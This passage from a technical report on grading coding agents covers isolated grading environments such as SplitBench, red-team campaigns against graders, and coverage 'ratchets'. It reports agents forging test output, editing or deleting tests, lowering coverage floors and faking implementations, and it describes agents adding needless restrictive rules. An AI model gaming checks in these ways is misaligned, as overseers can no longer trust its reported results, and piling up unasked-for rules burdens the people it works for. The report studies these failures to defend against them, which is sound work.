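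Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE both use a task format called Harbor, whose developers added the option of a separate grading environment in May 2026. The task's author lists the files to copy into that environment, and the grader can check only those files, not running processes (Harbor, 2026).

Inspect, an evaluation framework from UK AISI, falls between the first arrangement and the third. Its scorers run in Inspect's own process, outside the agent's environment. But when a scorer needs to run the agent's code, it typically runs it in the environment where the agent worked. The agent's code can't reach the scorer, but it may be able to falsify the results the scorer receives.

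A newer Harbor tool, the Rewardkit Worker, comes close to the third arrangement. It runs the submitted code under a restricted account inside the grading container. File permissions protect the expected answers, which stay in the same container. Each task's author chooses whether to use the tool. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it, so the results below for Terminal-Bench 2.0 may not apply to the benchmark's latest version.

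### Safeguards in a shared container

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 tasks that test whether coding agents can use the judgment of a senior engineer. In one task, a request to fix a typo conceals the risk that deploying the fix could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A fixed test suite can't judge such work well, so a model reads the agent's transcript, inspects and runs its code, and applies a hidden list of criteria.

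The grading happens in the agent's own container, with these safeguards:

- The agent can't see the project's history beyond its starting point, and the harness copies in the criteria only after the agent has finished.
- The agent and the grader can connect only to the servers that run their models.
- The harness stops any processes that the agent left running. The grader ignores instruction files left in the project.
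- Test output is evidence for the grader, never the score. The grader sees it next to the agent's changes, which makes a doctored test suite visible.
- The harness takes the grade directly from the grader's output, not from a file that the agent could have changed.
- The harness compares the grading program's hash with that of the official release, and records other signs of tampering, such as altered system packages.

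Treating test output as evidence is the most useful idea here, because a forged pass no longer decides the verdict. But the verdict now depends on a model that reads text written by the agent, including its final report. Heiner and colleagues found that three candidate graders agreed with human engineers on 85–86% of individual criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can apply the criteria to ordinary work, but the researchers don't report how well the safeguards withstand a deliberate attack.

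### What a fresh environment achieves

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of moving the grader on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Several models attacked the tasks in their original form, after the grader was automatically moved to a separate environment, and again after a weaker model had spent many rounds finding and repairing the remaining flaws. The table gives the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 passed without solving the task.

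| What the attacker had | Original | Separate environment | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The move more than halved the success rate of an attacker with no special knowledge, and it defeated most attacks based on published exploits. It hardly affected an attacker that could read the grading code. When it could read the code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 82.4% of attempts before the move and 89.9% after it.

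The first list of files to copy into the fresh grading environment was deliberately broad. It typically included the agent's whole working folder, so tampered files could be copied along with the real work. In one task, the agent's own test files could still replace the genuine ones until a repair limited the copying to the one file the agent was supposed to fix. Developers should therefore copy as little as possible into a fresh environment.

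Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, reached a more favourable estimate by another method. They collected 419 reward-hacking episodes from agents' runs on 178 benchmark tasks, then worked out which of them each of six isolation measures would have made impossible on its own. They sorted the weaknesses into seven kinds. For four of these kinds, a separate grading environment would have closed off the exploits in 82–95% of the affected tasks:

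- the agent sees protected information;
- the agent changes something that belongs to the grader;
- undeclared material enters the grading;
- the score comes from a source that the agent controls.

The other measures would have done less. Read-only task files would have prevented the second kind of exploit in about a third of the affected tasks. Running the agent under a restricted account would have prevented roughly half of the exploits of the first two kinds. Blocking the network would have prevented only 2%, because most of the exploits were local.

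Zheng and colleagues asked whether a separate environment would have stopped exploits that agents had used against existing set-ups, so their result is the better guide to how much cheating the change would prevent today. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, attackers could look for new exploits after the grader had moved, which makes it the better guide to what may happen if agents learn how the new grader works.

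None of the six measures had any effect on graders that treat a failure as a pass, or on criteria that don't capture the task. Isolation can also fail when the submitted work contains settings that the grader relies on. In one theorem-proving task, the grader rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, but the agent's submission had switched off the check that makes a proof trustworthy, and the agent received full marks.

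BenchShield is a monitoring system that looks for problems isolation misses. It records what the agent could see and change, what went into the grading and where the score came from, and separate models review the parts that need interpretation. It reached a conclusion on 126 of 144 test runs, and about 96% of those conclusions were correct. A model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. BenchShield never certified an exploit as a clean run. The full check cost $5 to $10 per run, so a developer might reserve it for important results.

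### How SplitBench reaches a verdict

SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over any environment that runs it. The grader therefore stays outside that environment, keeps the answers there, and accepts only values it can check. Houlamy and colleagues illustrate this with a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent must add a feature that picks out characters at regular intervals. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must give `"ace"`, which is every second character starting with the first.

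1. The agent works in its own environment, where it edits the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code. It can try out expressions there, but these trials don't count toward the verdict.
2. When the agent has finished, SplitBench shuts down the environment and captures the files that changed. It looks only in folders meant for the agent's work, and for this task it skips test files and compiled files.
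3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the original project and builds the interpreter. Any tool that the agent altered elsewhere stays behind.
4. The grader, which the paper calls the Oracle, releases the inputs for a test. They include `"abcdef"[::2]` but not `"ace"`.
5. A small program called an adapter runs the new interpreter on each input and returns the resulting values. It doesn't judge them.
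6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the expected format and size, so that malformed data can't disrupt the grader.
7. The grader compares each value with the answer it kept. The agent's work passes only if every test passes.

For this expression, the information is divided as follows:

```
Kept by the grader:               "abcdef"[::2]  should give  "ace"
Sent to the test environment:     "abcdef"[::2]
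Returned by the adapter:          "ace"
```

The original DeepSWE test holds the input, the answer and the comparison in one file, which runs in the same environment as the agent's code. In SplitBench, the verdict is J(o, a), where J compares the returned output o with the stored answer a. The agent's code can replace the adapter and return any o, but it can't change J or a. If the stored answer is `"ace"`, a message that all the tests passed has no effect, because J compares the output with `"ace"`.

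The agent's code could still pass by guessing. If each of k tests has m equally likely answers, random guesses pass all of them with probability (1/m)ᵏ. For five yes-or-no tests this is 1 in 32, and for five tests with ten possible answers each it is 1 in 100,000. Tests that check for a hard-to-guess value are therefore better than tests that check only for success or failure. The ABS task checks 109 expressions, many of which produce specific text or numbers.

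SplitBench runs each test, or each group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, in a fresh environment with no network access, then destroys that environment. One test can't affect another, and the code can't pass the inputs on to a later run. A crash or timeout inside the environment counts as a failure. If SplitBench's own infrastructure fails, the attempt gets no verdict and never counts as a pass.

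Some tasks can be graded without running any of the agent's code. In a Terminal-Bench chess task, the agent writes the best moves to a file, and the grader reads the file and compares the moves with the stored answers. A developer should use this kind of check wherever it is enough, because the agent's code can't interfere with the grading if it never runs.

The web shop could use the same division. A container would receive "45 products, 20 per page" and return a number, which a program outside the container would compare with 3. SplitBench's grading code can be public, but the hidden test data and a random seed for tests that generate their inputs must be kept secret.

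### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. For each task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading, keeping the original tests and what they check, and another looked for ways to break the result. They converted 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and 112 of DeepSWE's 113, for a total of 180. The median cost per task was about $10, and the median time was just under two hours.

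The second agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in each of 67 tasks. A developer who uses an agent to build a grader should expect the first version to have flaws.

To check that the converted tasks still graded honest work correctly, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt them, then graded the same files with both the original grader and SplitBench. The two graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent changed test files to fit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader ran whatever test files the agent left, while SplitBench ran the test files that came with the task. In another five, the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In the last, the program's behaviour depended on timing, so the same files could pass on one run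 and fail on the next.

The 98.7% excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting these as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%. The tasks stayed about as hard as before. Over two rounds, Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks under the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT passed 142 both times under the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench.

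### Attacks on SplitBench

The converting agents also prepared 429 attacks, each designed for a particular task. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which suggests that those graders are easy to deceive. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence that it resists attacks, because it included a converted task only after that task had rejected all of its prepared attacks.

A separate campaign provides a better test. Claude Opus 5.5 tried twice to pass each of the 180 tasks without solving it, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with both that description and the task's grading code. It never had the hidden answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the table covers the other 307.

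| Result | Design only | Design and grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the passes came from weak tests, which SplitBench inherits from the original benchmarks. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. When the researchers ran the original graders on the 47 passes of this kind, 40 also passed.

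The weak tests let an attacker through in 34 tasks, including 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks (43%) but only five of the 112 DeepSWE tasks (4%). The overall rejection rate of 75% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A developer should expect a lower rate with tests like Terminal-Bench's and a higher one with more thorough tests.

Weak tests can also pass faulty work when nobody is trying to exploit them. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 34.4% of the passing attempts it checked on five coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE, violated a requirement of the task. Separating the grader doesn't fix weak tests, so someone still has to repair them.

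The three faked implementations returned correct results without the code the task asked for. One task was to add certain statistics to a software library, but the agent's code got them from another library that could already calculate them. Another task had the same problem as guessing, because the attacker could work out the expected results, such as an error or a blocked call, from the task and the grading code.

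In a smaller campaign against the original graders, 71 of 96 completed attempts passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. The comparison somewhat favours SplitBench, because the attackers had adapted their work to the original graders. It also covers few attempts, because the model's safeguards intervened in the other 264 attempts.

The main campaign was also limited because the attacker made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. The attacker's instructions forbade it to break out of the container or attack SplitBench's network controls, so the results don't show whether the container or the controls would withstand such attacks.

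### What SplitBench cannot judge

SplitBench's grader sees only the files that the agent left and the values that its code returned. This leaves several things that it can't judge or prevent:

- It can't tell how the agent produced the work. A solution that the agent copied from a public website looks the same as one it wrote itself.
- It can't tell whether the tests capture what the developer wanted.
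- It can't grade a result that is more than a set of files, such as a running service or a change to protected system settings. The researchers excluded ten Terminal-Bench tasks for reasons of this kind.
- It can't enforce a speed target, because the agent's code controls the environment where the timing would take place. Four more tasks dropped out for this reason.
- It can't stop an agent from misusing a website that the task allows. The network controls check where a connection goes, but not what the agent does there.
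- It can't withstand a flaw in the container software that lets the agent's code escape. A virtual machine, which gives each environment its own operating system, would be a stronger barrier, but it can have flaws too.

SplitBench also makes an exception to the rule against accepting reports. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. Converting each one would have taken a lot of work, so in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions SplitBench accepts the original test program's report on them. The agent's code can forge that report. Forging it isn't enough to pass the task, because SplitBench still checks the new feature by its values, but it could hide that the agent's changes broke something else.

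Some of these gaps call for a review of how the agent worked. SplitBench keeps a trusted record of every request to the model, and the stored files contain the code of the faked implementations. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that people or automated monitors read these records, but that a person make any resulting decision. The agent writes much of its own transcript, so if a monitor could change the verdict automatically, the agent could again influence its grade.

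## Ratchets: requirements that can be tightened but not loosened

The protections described so far keep the criteria fixed for one task. Some requirements, such as minimum test coverage (the share of a program's lines that run at least once during its tests), apply to every task and may stay in force for years. Keeping them fixed for that long would be impractical, because people will want to raise them as the project improves. A ratchet lets anyone, including an agent, tighten a requirement, but only a separate authority may loosen it.

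### The rule for thresholds and for tests

Let bₜ be a minimum, such as a coverage floor, after the t-th change to a project. The ratchet requires

bₜ₊₁ ≥ bₜ.

For a maximum, such as a limit on the number of warnings, the inequality points the other way. For a set of tests, Tₜ, the rule is

Tₜ ⊆ Tₜ₊₁,

which means that each version of the set contains the last. An agent that keeps a test's name but deletes the check inside it breaks this rule, so the harness has to compare the contents of the tests as well as their names.

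Under both rules, work that would have failed before can't pass now. If Aₜ is all the work that would pass at time t, then Aₜ₊₁ ⊆ Aₜ. Rewriting a test so that it catches more faults also satisfies this condition, even though the new set of tests no longer contains the old one. A script can't easily confirm that a rewritten test is stricter, so simple ratchets allow additions and send edits to a person.

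A ratchet restricts changes to the criterion and lets the work get worse as long as it still meets that criterion. A loop that keeps its best attempt, like Karpathy's autoresearch, resembles a ratchet because its best score never falls, but its criterion stays the same and it discards any work that scores worse. If coverage is 86% and the floor is 80%, a change that lowers coverage to 83% passes the ratchet, while a loop that keeps only the best coverage would reject it. The two behave the same way if the harness sets the floor to the highest coverage it has ever measured, which causes trouble when the measurements are noisy.

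### A coverage floor and a list of skipped tests

*Coverage ratchet*, a guide for maintainers of the Bernstein software project, describes a coverage floor stored in a baseline file. The file records the highest total coverage measured on the project's main version (77.51% in the guide's example) and the minimum coverage for the lines that a change touches, which starts at 85%.

After each update to the main version, a script compares the new total with the stored one. If the total has risen, the script proposes a one-line change to the baseline file, and a person reviews it. If the total has dropped by more than 0.05 percentage points, the script reports it. For the second number, a weekly job can propose raising the minimum by one point, up to 90%, and a person can decline. Both checks start as warnings that don't block anything, so people on the project can see how often they would fire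 before relying on them.

The second kind of ratchet covers skipped tests. Developers can mark a test so that the test program ignores it, usually meaning to restore it soon. *Specify in practice*, a worked example from a handbook on directing coding agents, uses an automatic check that lists the skipped tests when an agent's session starts and again when the agent submits its change. If the list has grown, the submission fails. It also fails if the project has fewer tests than before, since an agent could otherwise delete a test instead of skipping it. An agent that thinks a test is wrong has to tell a person.

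TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, keeps an inventory called *Test Quarantines* that gives a reason for every skipped test. Anyone who skips another test must add a row, and the project's rules forbid skipping a test just to get past a failing check.

A list of named tests is harder to evade than a count. ESLint, a tool that looks for likely errors in JavaScript code, lets a project tolerate old violations of a rule while blocking new ones. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) explains that the tool records only the number of violations in each file. If a file had two and now has five, ESLint reports all five because the count doesn't show which are new. Someone could therefore fix one old violation and add a new one of the same kind without ESLint reporting it.

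A ratchet also needs to tighten as soon as the project improves. Suppose a project allows 40 lines to go untested and an agent writes tests for ten of them. Unless the limit drops to 30, the next agent can leave ten new lines untested. ESLint's manual page *Bulk Suppressions* describes a check that prevents this by failing the run if the record of tolerated violations still includes any that have been fixed, though developers can turn the check off. Hegel's *Code Coverage*, a set of instructions for agents working on that project, warns that "the ratchet is not a budget" and that earlier reductions don't give an agent permission to exclude new lines. Imbue's *ratchets*, a tool that enforces similar limits, calls them budgets, but they can only shrink.

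Hegel's limit applies to lines that developers have excluded from the coverage measurement. This closes a gap in an ordinary coverage floor, because excluding untested code raises the percentage without any new tests.

### The case for a one-way rule

One reason to use a ratchet is that an agent can gain from loosening a requirement. If its change leaves test coverage below the required minimum, the agent can write more tests or lower the minimum by editing one number. Agents that edit or delete tests to get a passing result have the same incentive.

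The second premise is that a small cut usually has a plausible local reason, which may be correct. Suppose the web shop has 10,000 lines of code and its tests cover 8,000 of them. If someone deletes 500 covered lines that the shop no longer uses, coverage falls from 80% to 78.9%, even though the deletion improves the code.

Larger cuts can also sound reasonable. *Adjust code coverage thresholds to match vitest config* (pheuberger, 2026) lowered a small project's coverage requirements, which had been 80% on every measure, to 45% for lines and 60% for functions so that they matched another settings file. Its branch name began with "claude/increase-code-coverage", which suggests that an agent made the change while working on raising coverage. Making two conflicting files agree is sensible, but the change did so by adopting the lower numbers, and the project merged it.

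Third, an agent without memory of earlier sessions doesn't see how the cuts add up. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes this happening to test data. One agent created a test user, later agents reused it in their own tests, and eventually a change to one test broke an unrelated one. Each choice made sense in its own session, and Meiklejohn, who reviewed the changes one feature at a time, didn't notice the pattern either.

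The last premise is that a script can check the direction of a change with little computation, because it only has to compare two numbers or two lists, without judging anyone's reasons. Perfetto, a tool for analysing software performance, has a script called *check ratchet* that counts uses of outdated code and fails if the count has gone up. The computation stays small only if the check uses measurements the project already makes. *The Tax on the Happy Path* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes switching off the permit system for agents partly because it re-ran tests that the project was about to run anyway.

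Together, these premises support preventing the agent from loosening requirements and leaving that decision to someone who can see the requirements' history. Most of the evidence comes from individual projects, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

### Twenty cuts of half a point

Suppose the shop keeps 10,000 lines of code and a coverage floor of 80%. In each of 20 sessions, an agent's change leaves coverage half a point short, and the agent lowers the floor to match:

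80 − 20 × 0.5 = 70.

Each cut lets an agent leave another 50 lines untested. After 20 cuts, the number of untested lines has grown from 2,000 to 3,000, but no reviewer has seen a change larger than half a point. A rule against cuts of more than one point would have allowed all 20, while a ratchet would have blocked the first.

### Reward Engine's ratchet on accuracy

A coverage floor stops criteria from becoming less strict, but a strict criterion can still be wrong. *Reward Engine*, the system that writes its own checks for office tasks, uses a ratchet to protect the accuracy of its checks instead. Before freezing them for a round, it tests them on labelled examples and repairs any that give wrong judgments. The ratchet stops a repair for one example from spoiling the result on another.

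In one illustration from Feng and colleagues, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, but the source data gives 78%. A check should fail this report and pass a correct one. The labelled examples therefore include work that should pass, work with a deliberate error, and near misses. Language models that haven't seen the checks assign the labels.

Let Rᵥ be version v of the checks, and define:

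- Qᵥ, all the labelled examples collected so far;
- Gᵥ, the examples in Qᵥ on which Rᵥ agrees with the label;
- Fᵥ, the newly added examples on which Rᵥ disagrees with the label.

The system tries each proposed repair, R′, on all of Qᵥ. Let G′ be the examples on which R′ agrees with the label and U′ those on which it reaches no judgment. The acceptance rule has three conditions:

1. Gᵥ ⊆ G′, so the repair loses no example that the checks already judged correctly.
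2. Fᵥ ∩ G′ ≠ ∅, so it fixes at least one new failure.
3. U′ = ∅, so it leaves no example undecided.

If the repair meets all three, R′ becomes Rᵥ₊₁. Otherwise the old checks stay and Rᵥ₊₁ = Rᵥ. The implementation adds some further safeguards, but these conditions are enough to prove the ratchet property:

Gᵥ ⊆ Gᵥ₊₁.

The system never discards an example, so Qᵥ ⊆ Qᵥ₊₁, and it records each version's judgments once and reuses them. If it rejects the repair, the checks are unchanged and still agree with every label they agreed with before. If it accepts the repair, the new checks agree on all of G′, so G′ ⊆ Gᵥ₊₁. The first condition requires Gᵥ ⊆ G′, so Gᵥ ⊆ Gᵥ₊₁ in this case too.

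The second condition also limits the number of repairs. Each accepted repair adds to the agreed set at least one example that the old checks got wrong. The set starts with |G₀| examples and can't grow larger than the final collection, Q, so the system can accept at most

|Q| − |G₀|

repairs. If the first checks agree with 14 labels and the collection ends with 20 examples, the limit is six. The share of correct judgments can still fall along the way. Checks that agree with 14 of 16 labels are right 87.5% of the time, but if the system then adds four examples and the checks get them all wrong, the share drops to 70%.

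Feng and colleagues state three limits to this guarantee. First, it depends on labels that come from models and may be wrong, and the ratchet preserves agreement with wrong labels as firmly as with correct ones. Second, it covers only the examples collected so far. Third, it applies only to repairs made before the system freezes the checks for a round. Between rounds, the person running the system sets the rules for revising the checks, and those rules may allow earlier agreement to be lost. The ratchet also has a practical drawback, since a single example that no version can decide will block every later repair.

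Unlike a coverage floor, this ratchet lets the system loosen a check that wrongly fails good reports. The examples with deliberate errors help prevent the system from loosening the check too far.

### Wrong requirements become permanent

An ordinary ratchet protects bad tests as firmly as good ones. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild existing apps, describes a generated test that typed into a web page before the page was ready, so the page lost the input. This fault came from how the test was written and didn't reflect real use. To pass the test, the agent bypassed the web framework's normal input handling. With a ratchet on the tests, every later version of the page would need a similar workaround.

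A project can reduce this risk by checking a new test before the ratchet protects it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training agents for long programming tasks, lets an agent strengthen a task's tests or add new ones but not weaken them. A known correct solution must still pass the revised tests, and the original faulty program must still fail them. The agent can also decide that the tests are already strong enough, as it did for 281 tasks. Checking against one correct solution can't catch every excessive requirement, though, because other valid solutions may work differently.

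Some bad tests will get through anyway. The separate authority can remove them, so a ratchet makes a mistake slower to correct but not permanent. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on whether someone responds when an agent reports a problem.

### Useless rules pile up

Agents allowed to tighten requirements freely may add rules that serve no purpose. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the correct action was to add nothing.

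In the experiment, a model read records of a simple board game and chose from four optional additions to the harness around a game-playing agent. One was a guard against "special-rule violations", which in practice blocked illegal castling, a chess move that the game's move generator could not produce. Every move in the main test records was labelled "legal", so no guard was needed. The researchers ran five models from three Chinese developers 12 times each under every condition, for 60 runs per condition.

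No run added the guard when the records had no unusual features. When a few games repeated a square, which broke no rule, 15 of 60 runs added it and cited violations that had not occurred. Most of those 15 runs came from one model, GLM-5.1. The models could recognize a real problem, since all 60 runs added the guard when the researchers inserted illegal castling moves.

The original instructions said that the model was looking at failing games. When the instructions were neutral, no run added the guard. No run added it either when the original instructions stayed but the records came with a sentence saying that the list of rules was complete. In 180 runs with patterns that didn't resemble a familiar board-game rule, the model added no false guards.

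The models then ran in a loop with neutral instructions. The loop could add guards but never remove them, and it accepted any addition that didn't lower the score. The score was already perfect, so a useless guard always qualified. The false guard was in one of 60 runs after the first round, then in eight, ten and 11 after the next three. It therefore entered about 5% of the remaining runs per round. If that rate held, a run would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of picking up the guard within 20 rounds.

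Requiring the score to improve helped but did not always keep the false guard out. When some games contained real failures, two of 60 runs added the false guard alongside useful ones, and the combined change raised the score. The third rule worked best, accepting a guard only if the model cited a game with a real failure that the guard prevented. No run then added the false guard, and all 60 still added the two useful ones.

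This is good evidence of how a one-way loop can go wrong, but the rates may not carry over to other settings, because the experiment used one artificial game and exact rules decided whether a failure was real. The false guard also did no harm to play, but in a real project it would slow runs and make the harness harder to understand.

Real projects accumulate rules in much the same way. spacebrr's *the agents were writing their own rules. we didn't ask them to* (2026) reports that agents made dozens of additions to their shared instructions in 30 days, all of them restrictions. One agent, after making a bad change, added a ban on editing the automatic checks without a formal decision. Each addition had a reason at the time, and no agent saw the total in its session. The same was true of the 20 cuts to the coverage floor, except that here the agents kept tightening. The team began marking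 which instructions came from the founder and which from agents, so that later agents would know which were safer to revise.

A growing test suite can also be costly. In one night, Meiklejohn saw 49 of 168 automatic test runs fail, mostly because of shared test data rather than the changes being tested. The night used about $180 of computing quota. Under a strict rule that each version of the suite must keep every test from the previous one, nobody could have merged or replaced those tests without special permission.

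The obvious remedy is to ask for evidence for adding a rule as well as for removing one. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, recommends adding a constraint only after seeing a real failure, and removing it only when a more capable model has made it unnecessary. A project could let an agent propose a replacement for a test if the new test detects every deliberately introduced fault that the old one detected.

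Agents can help with pruning, but they shouldn't make the final decision. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to take a second look, the models removed the false guard 88% of the time. But when given incorrect figures on how much each guard helped, they removed useful guards just as readily.

### A lucky reading sets the bar too high

Some tools tighten requirements automatically. Vitest's *coverage* page describes an option that updates the coverage thresholds in the settings file whenever measured coverage exceeds them. Jest-Ratchet, an add-on for another JavaScript testing tool, does this by default for every gain of 0.01%. This causes trouble if the measurement varies by chance, because a high reading raises the threshold and later low readings don't bring it back down.

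Suppose a project measures the same unchanged code 50 times, and the readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest reading exceeds the true value on average by

σ × ∫ x · 50 φ(x) Φ(x)⁴⁹ dx ≈ 2.25σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below x. A bar set at that reading is about 2.25 standard deviations too high.

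The next reading has a 50/51 chance, or 98%, of falling short of the highest of the first 50, because each of the 51 readings is equally likely to be the highest if no two tie. This is true whatever the distribution of the errors.

The size of the problem depends on the measure. In a proposed change to Vitest, Battjmo (2025) reported that coverage of the same code varied by up to 0.03%, which was enough to make runs fail arbitrarily. A pass rate varies far more. If an agent has a true pass rate of 80%, its score on 100 test cases has a standard deviation of four points. The best of 50 scores would then set the requirement at about 89%, which an equally good agent would almost never meet.

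A tolerance is enough for small variations. Bernstein's tolerance of 0.05 points, for example, is larger than the variation that Battjmo saw. Vitest accepts a function that rounds each new threshold down, for example from 95.85% to 95%, and Jest-Ratchet has a similar setting. For a pass rate, the project should average several runs before raising the required rate. Averaging 16 independent runs would reduce the standard deviation from four points to one. The Ladder's margin serves a similar purpose in competitions.

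The tolerance should apply to the stored bar, not to the previous measurement. If each change may lower coverage by 0.05 points from the previous measurement, 200 changes can lower it by ten points. If the bar is fixed, the same tolerance allows a total drop of 0.05 points.

### Rising bars can discourage effort

In economics, the "ratchet effect" occurs when good performance leads to a higher target. A factory manager who beats this year's target may get a harder one next year, and so has a reason to hold back. Martin Weitzman analysed the problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

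In Weitzman's model, a worker earns a bonus of p for each unit above the target. Each period, the target moves by a fraction λ of the gap between the worker's output and the target. One extra unit now earns p, but raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the worker discounts future income at a rate r per period, the lost bonuses are worth pλ/(r + λ). The remaining incentive is

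p × r/(r + λ).

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a sixth of the original bonus is left. The target in this model can also fall after a bad period. A target that can never fall can discourage effort even more, because an extra unit earns the bonus once and may reduce it in every later period.

The ratchet effect requires a worker who expects to face the later bar. An agent with no memory between sessions has little reason to hold back, although one that keeps notes might. Human developers can certainly have a reason, and they may also avoid improvements that would take extra work to get past a bar. In the 2025 forum post *When Quality Gates Punish Real Coverage Gains*, a developer describes adding AI-generated tests to an old library with 43% coverage and fixing some known problems along the way. The project required 80% coverage on changed lines, and the developer reached only 75%. Part of the solution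 was to restore one file to its original state, including its problems. The requirement discouraged useful work, but this isn't the ratchet effect itself because the bar stayed at the same level.

Raising a requirement on a schedule avoids the ratchet effect, because better work today doesn't raise tomorrow's target. molecule-core, a software project that uses agents, planned in its *Coverage Floor* policy (2026) to raise the minimum total test coverage for one part of its code from 25% in April 2026 to 70% in October. Bernstein's weekly increase of one point stops at 90%. However, a scheduled requirement can rise faster than the project can keep up, and developers or agents may then add worthless tests to meet it.

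### Coverage can rise through empty tests

Coverage records which lines ran, not whether anything checked the result. A test could call the web shop's paging function with 45 products and ignore the result. Every line of the function would count as covered, even though it still returned 2 instead of 3.

Agents can produce weak tests without trying to cheat. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for enforcing test-driven work, cites research showing that agents use mocks in a larger share of their changes than human developers do. Mocks are stand-ins for real components, so tests that use them check less real behaviour. In *Rebuild Dossier*, one test checked only that three fixed pieces of text appeared on a page, and the agent built a page with that text and no working features.

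A coverage floor is good at finding untested code but poor at showing whether the tests are any good. To ratchet test quality, a project can set a floor on its mutation testing score, the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests detect. This score takes longer to measure than coverage, so the project could measure it weekly or only for changed files.

Separate coverage minimums for important files also catch gaps that a codebase-wide total can hide. An audit of molecule-core found critical files with no coverage, although their test files had hundreds of lines. The only enforced minimum was 25% for the whole codebase, so these files could lose all their coverage without failing a check. The project then added a minimum for each security-critical file.

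### Procedures for loosening a standing bar

Every project will sometimes have a good reason to accept a result that falls below its current requirement. Without an official way to do this, people will turn the ratchet off or work around it. The official procedure should be easy enough to use but leave a clear record.

Molecule-core grants exceptions for single files, which is better than lowering the floor for every file. Each exception must name the file, give a reason, link to a record of the planned fix, and expire after 14 days. By then, either someone has fixed the coverage or the project accepts the gap as a known debt. Allowing the project to accept the gap is a weakness, because it can make a temporary exception permanent.

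For the web shop, the baseline file could look like this:

```json
{
  "floor_per_file": 80.0,
  "tolerance": 0.05,
  "exceptions": [
    { "file": "bank_transfer.py",
      "floor": 60.0,
      "reason": "The bank's test server is offline",
      "approved_by": "lead developer",
      "expires": "2026-12-19" }
  ]
}
```

When an agent submits a change, the harness would:

1. read the floor, the tolerance and the exceptions from the main version of the project, not from the agent's copy;
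2. compare the coverage of each file with its floor, minus the tolerance, and ignore any exception that has expired;
3. block the change if it lowers a floor, widens the tolerance, adds or extends an exception, or excludes more code from the measurement, until a named person approves it.

The person's approval has to come through an account that the agent can't use. In *Specify in practice*, the agent has no tool for merging its own changes, and Hegel's instructions require explicit human permission for each exclusion. The service that hosts the code can enforce the approval requirement, as it can for changes to locked tests.

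Approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees only the latest cut and not the whole decline. In the example with 20 cuts, the request for the 12th should include the proposed change from 74.5% to 74%, the original floor of 80%, and the fact that agents have already lowered it 11 times.

A written reason helps the next reviewer decide whether the exception still makes sense. Bernstein requires only a one-line reason, in the same change that lowers the baseline. Its guide lists cases where a lower number may be legitimate, such as deleting code, and warns against lowering the baseline because of an incomplete measurement, since the next complete run will correct the figure.

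An expiry date matters most for agents, because an agent won't remember in a later session that an exception was meant to be temporary. When the date passes, the harness should restore the old floor automatically, so keeping the exception requires a new approval.

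## When the frozen criteria are wrong or out of date

If a frozen test expects the wrong answer, an agent may be able to raise its score only by making the work worse.

### Wrong, incomplete and outdated criteria

Suppose customers of the web shop may return a product within 30 days of its delivery. The tests for this rule could have three kinds of fault:

- A test is wrong if it requires the shop to refuse a return on the 30th day.
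- The tests are incomplete if none of them covers an order that arrives in two parcels. Code that counts from the first parcel would pass, and customers would have less time to return whatever came in the second.
- The tests are outdated if the shop extends the period to 60 days and they still require a refusal on day 31.

Wrong tests are often the easiest to notice, because good work fails them and someone asks why. Incomplete tests lack this warning sign, and the weak tests in 34 of the SplitBench tasks went unnoticed until an attacker passed them. Outdated tests usually fail once the code changes, but some keep passing without checking anything useful.

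A developer needs evidence of what the requirement meant all along to correct a wrong test, and evidence that the requirement has changed to replace an outdated one. Unlike work that passed a wrong test, work that passed an outdated test was right at the time.

### Faults that survived expert review

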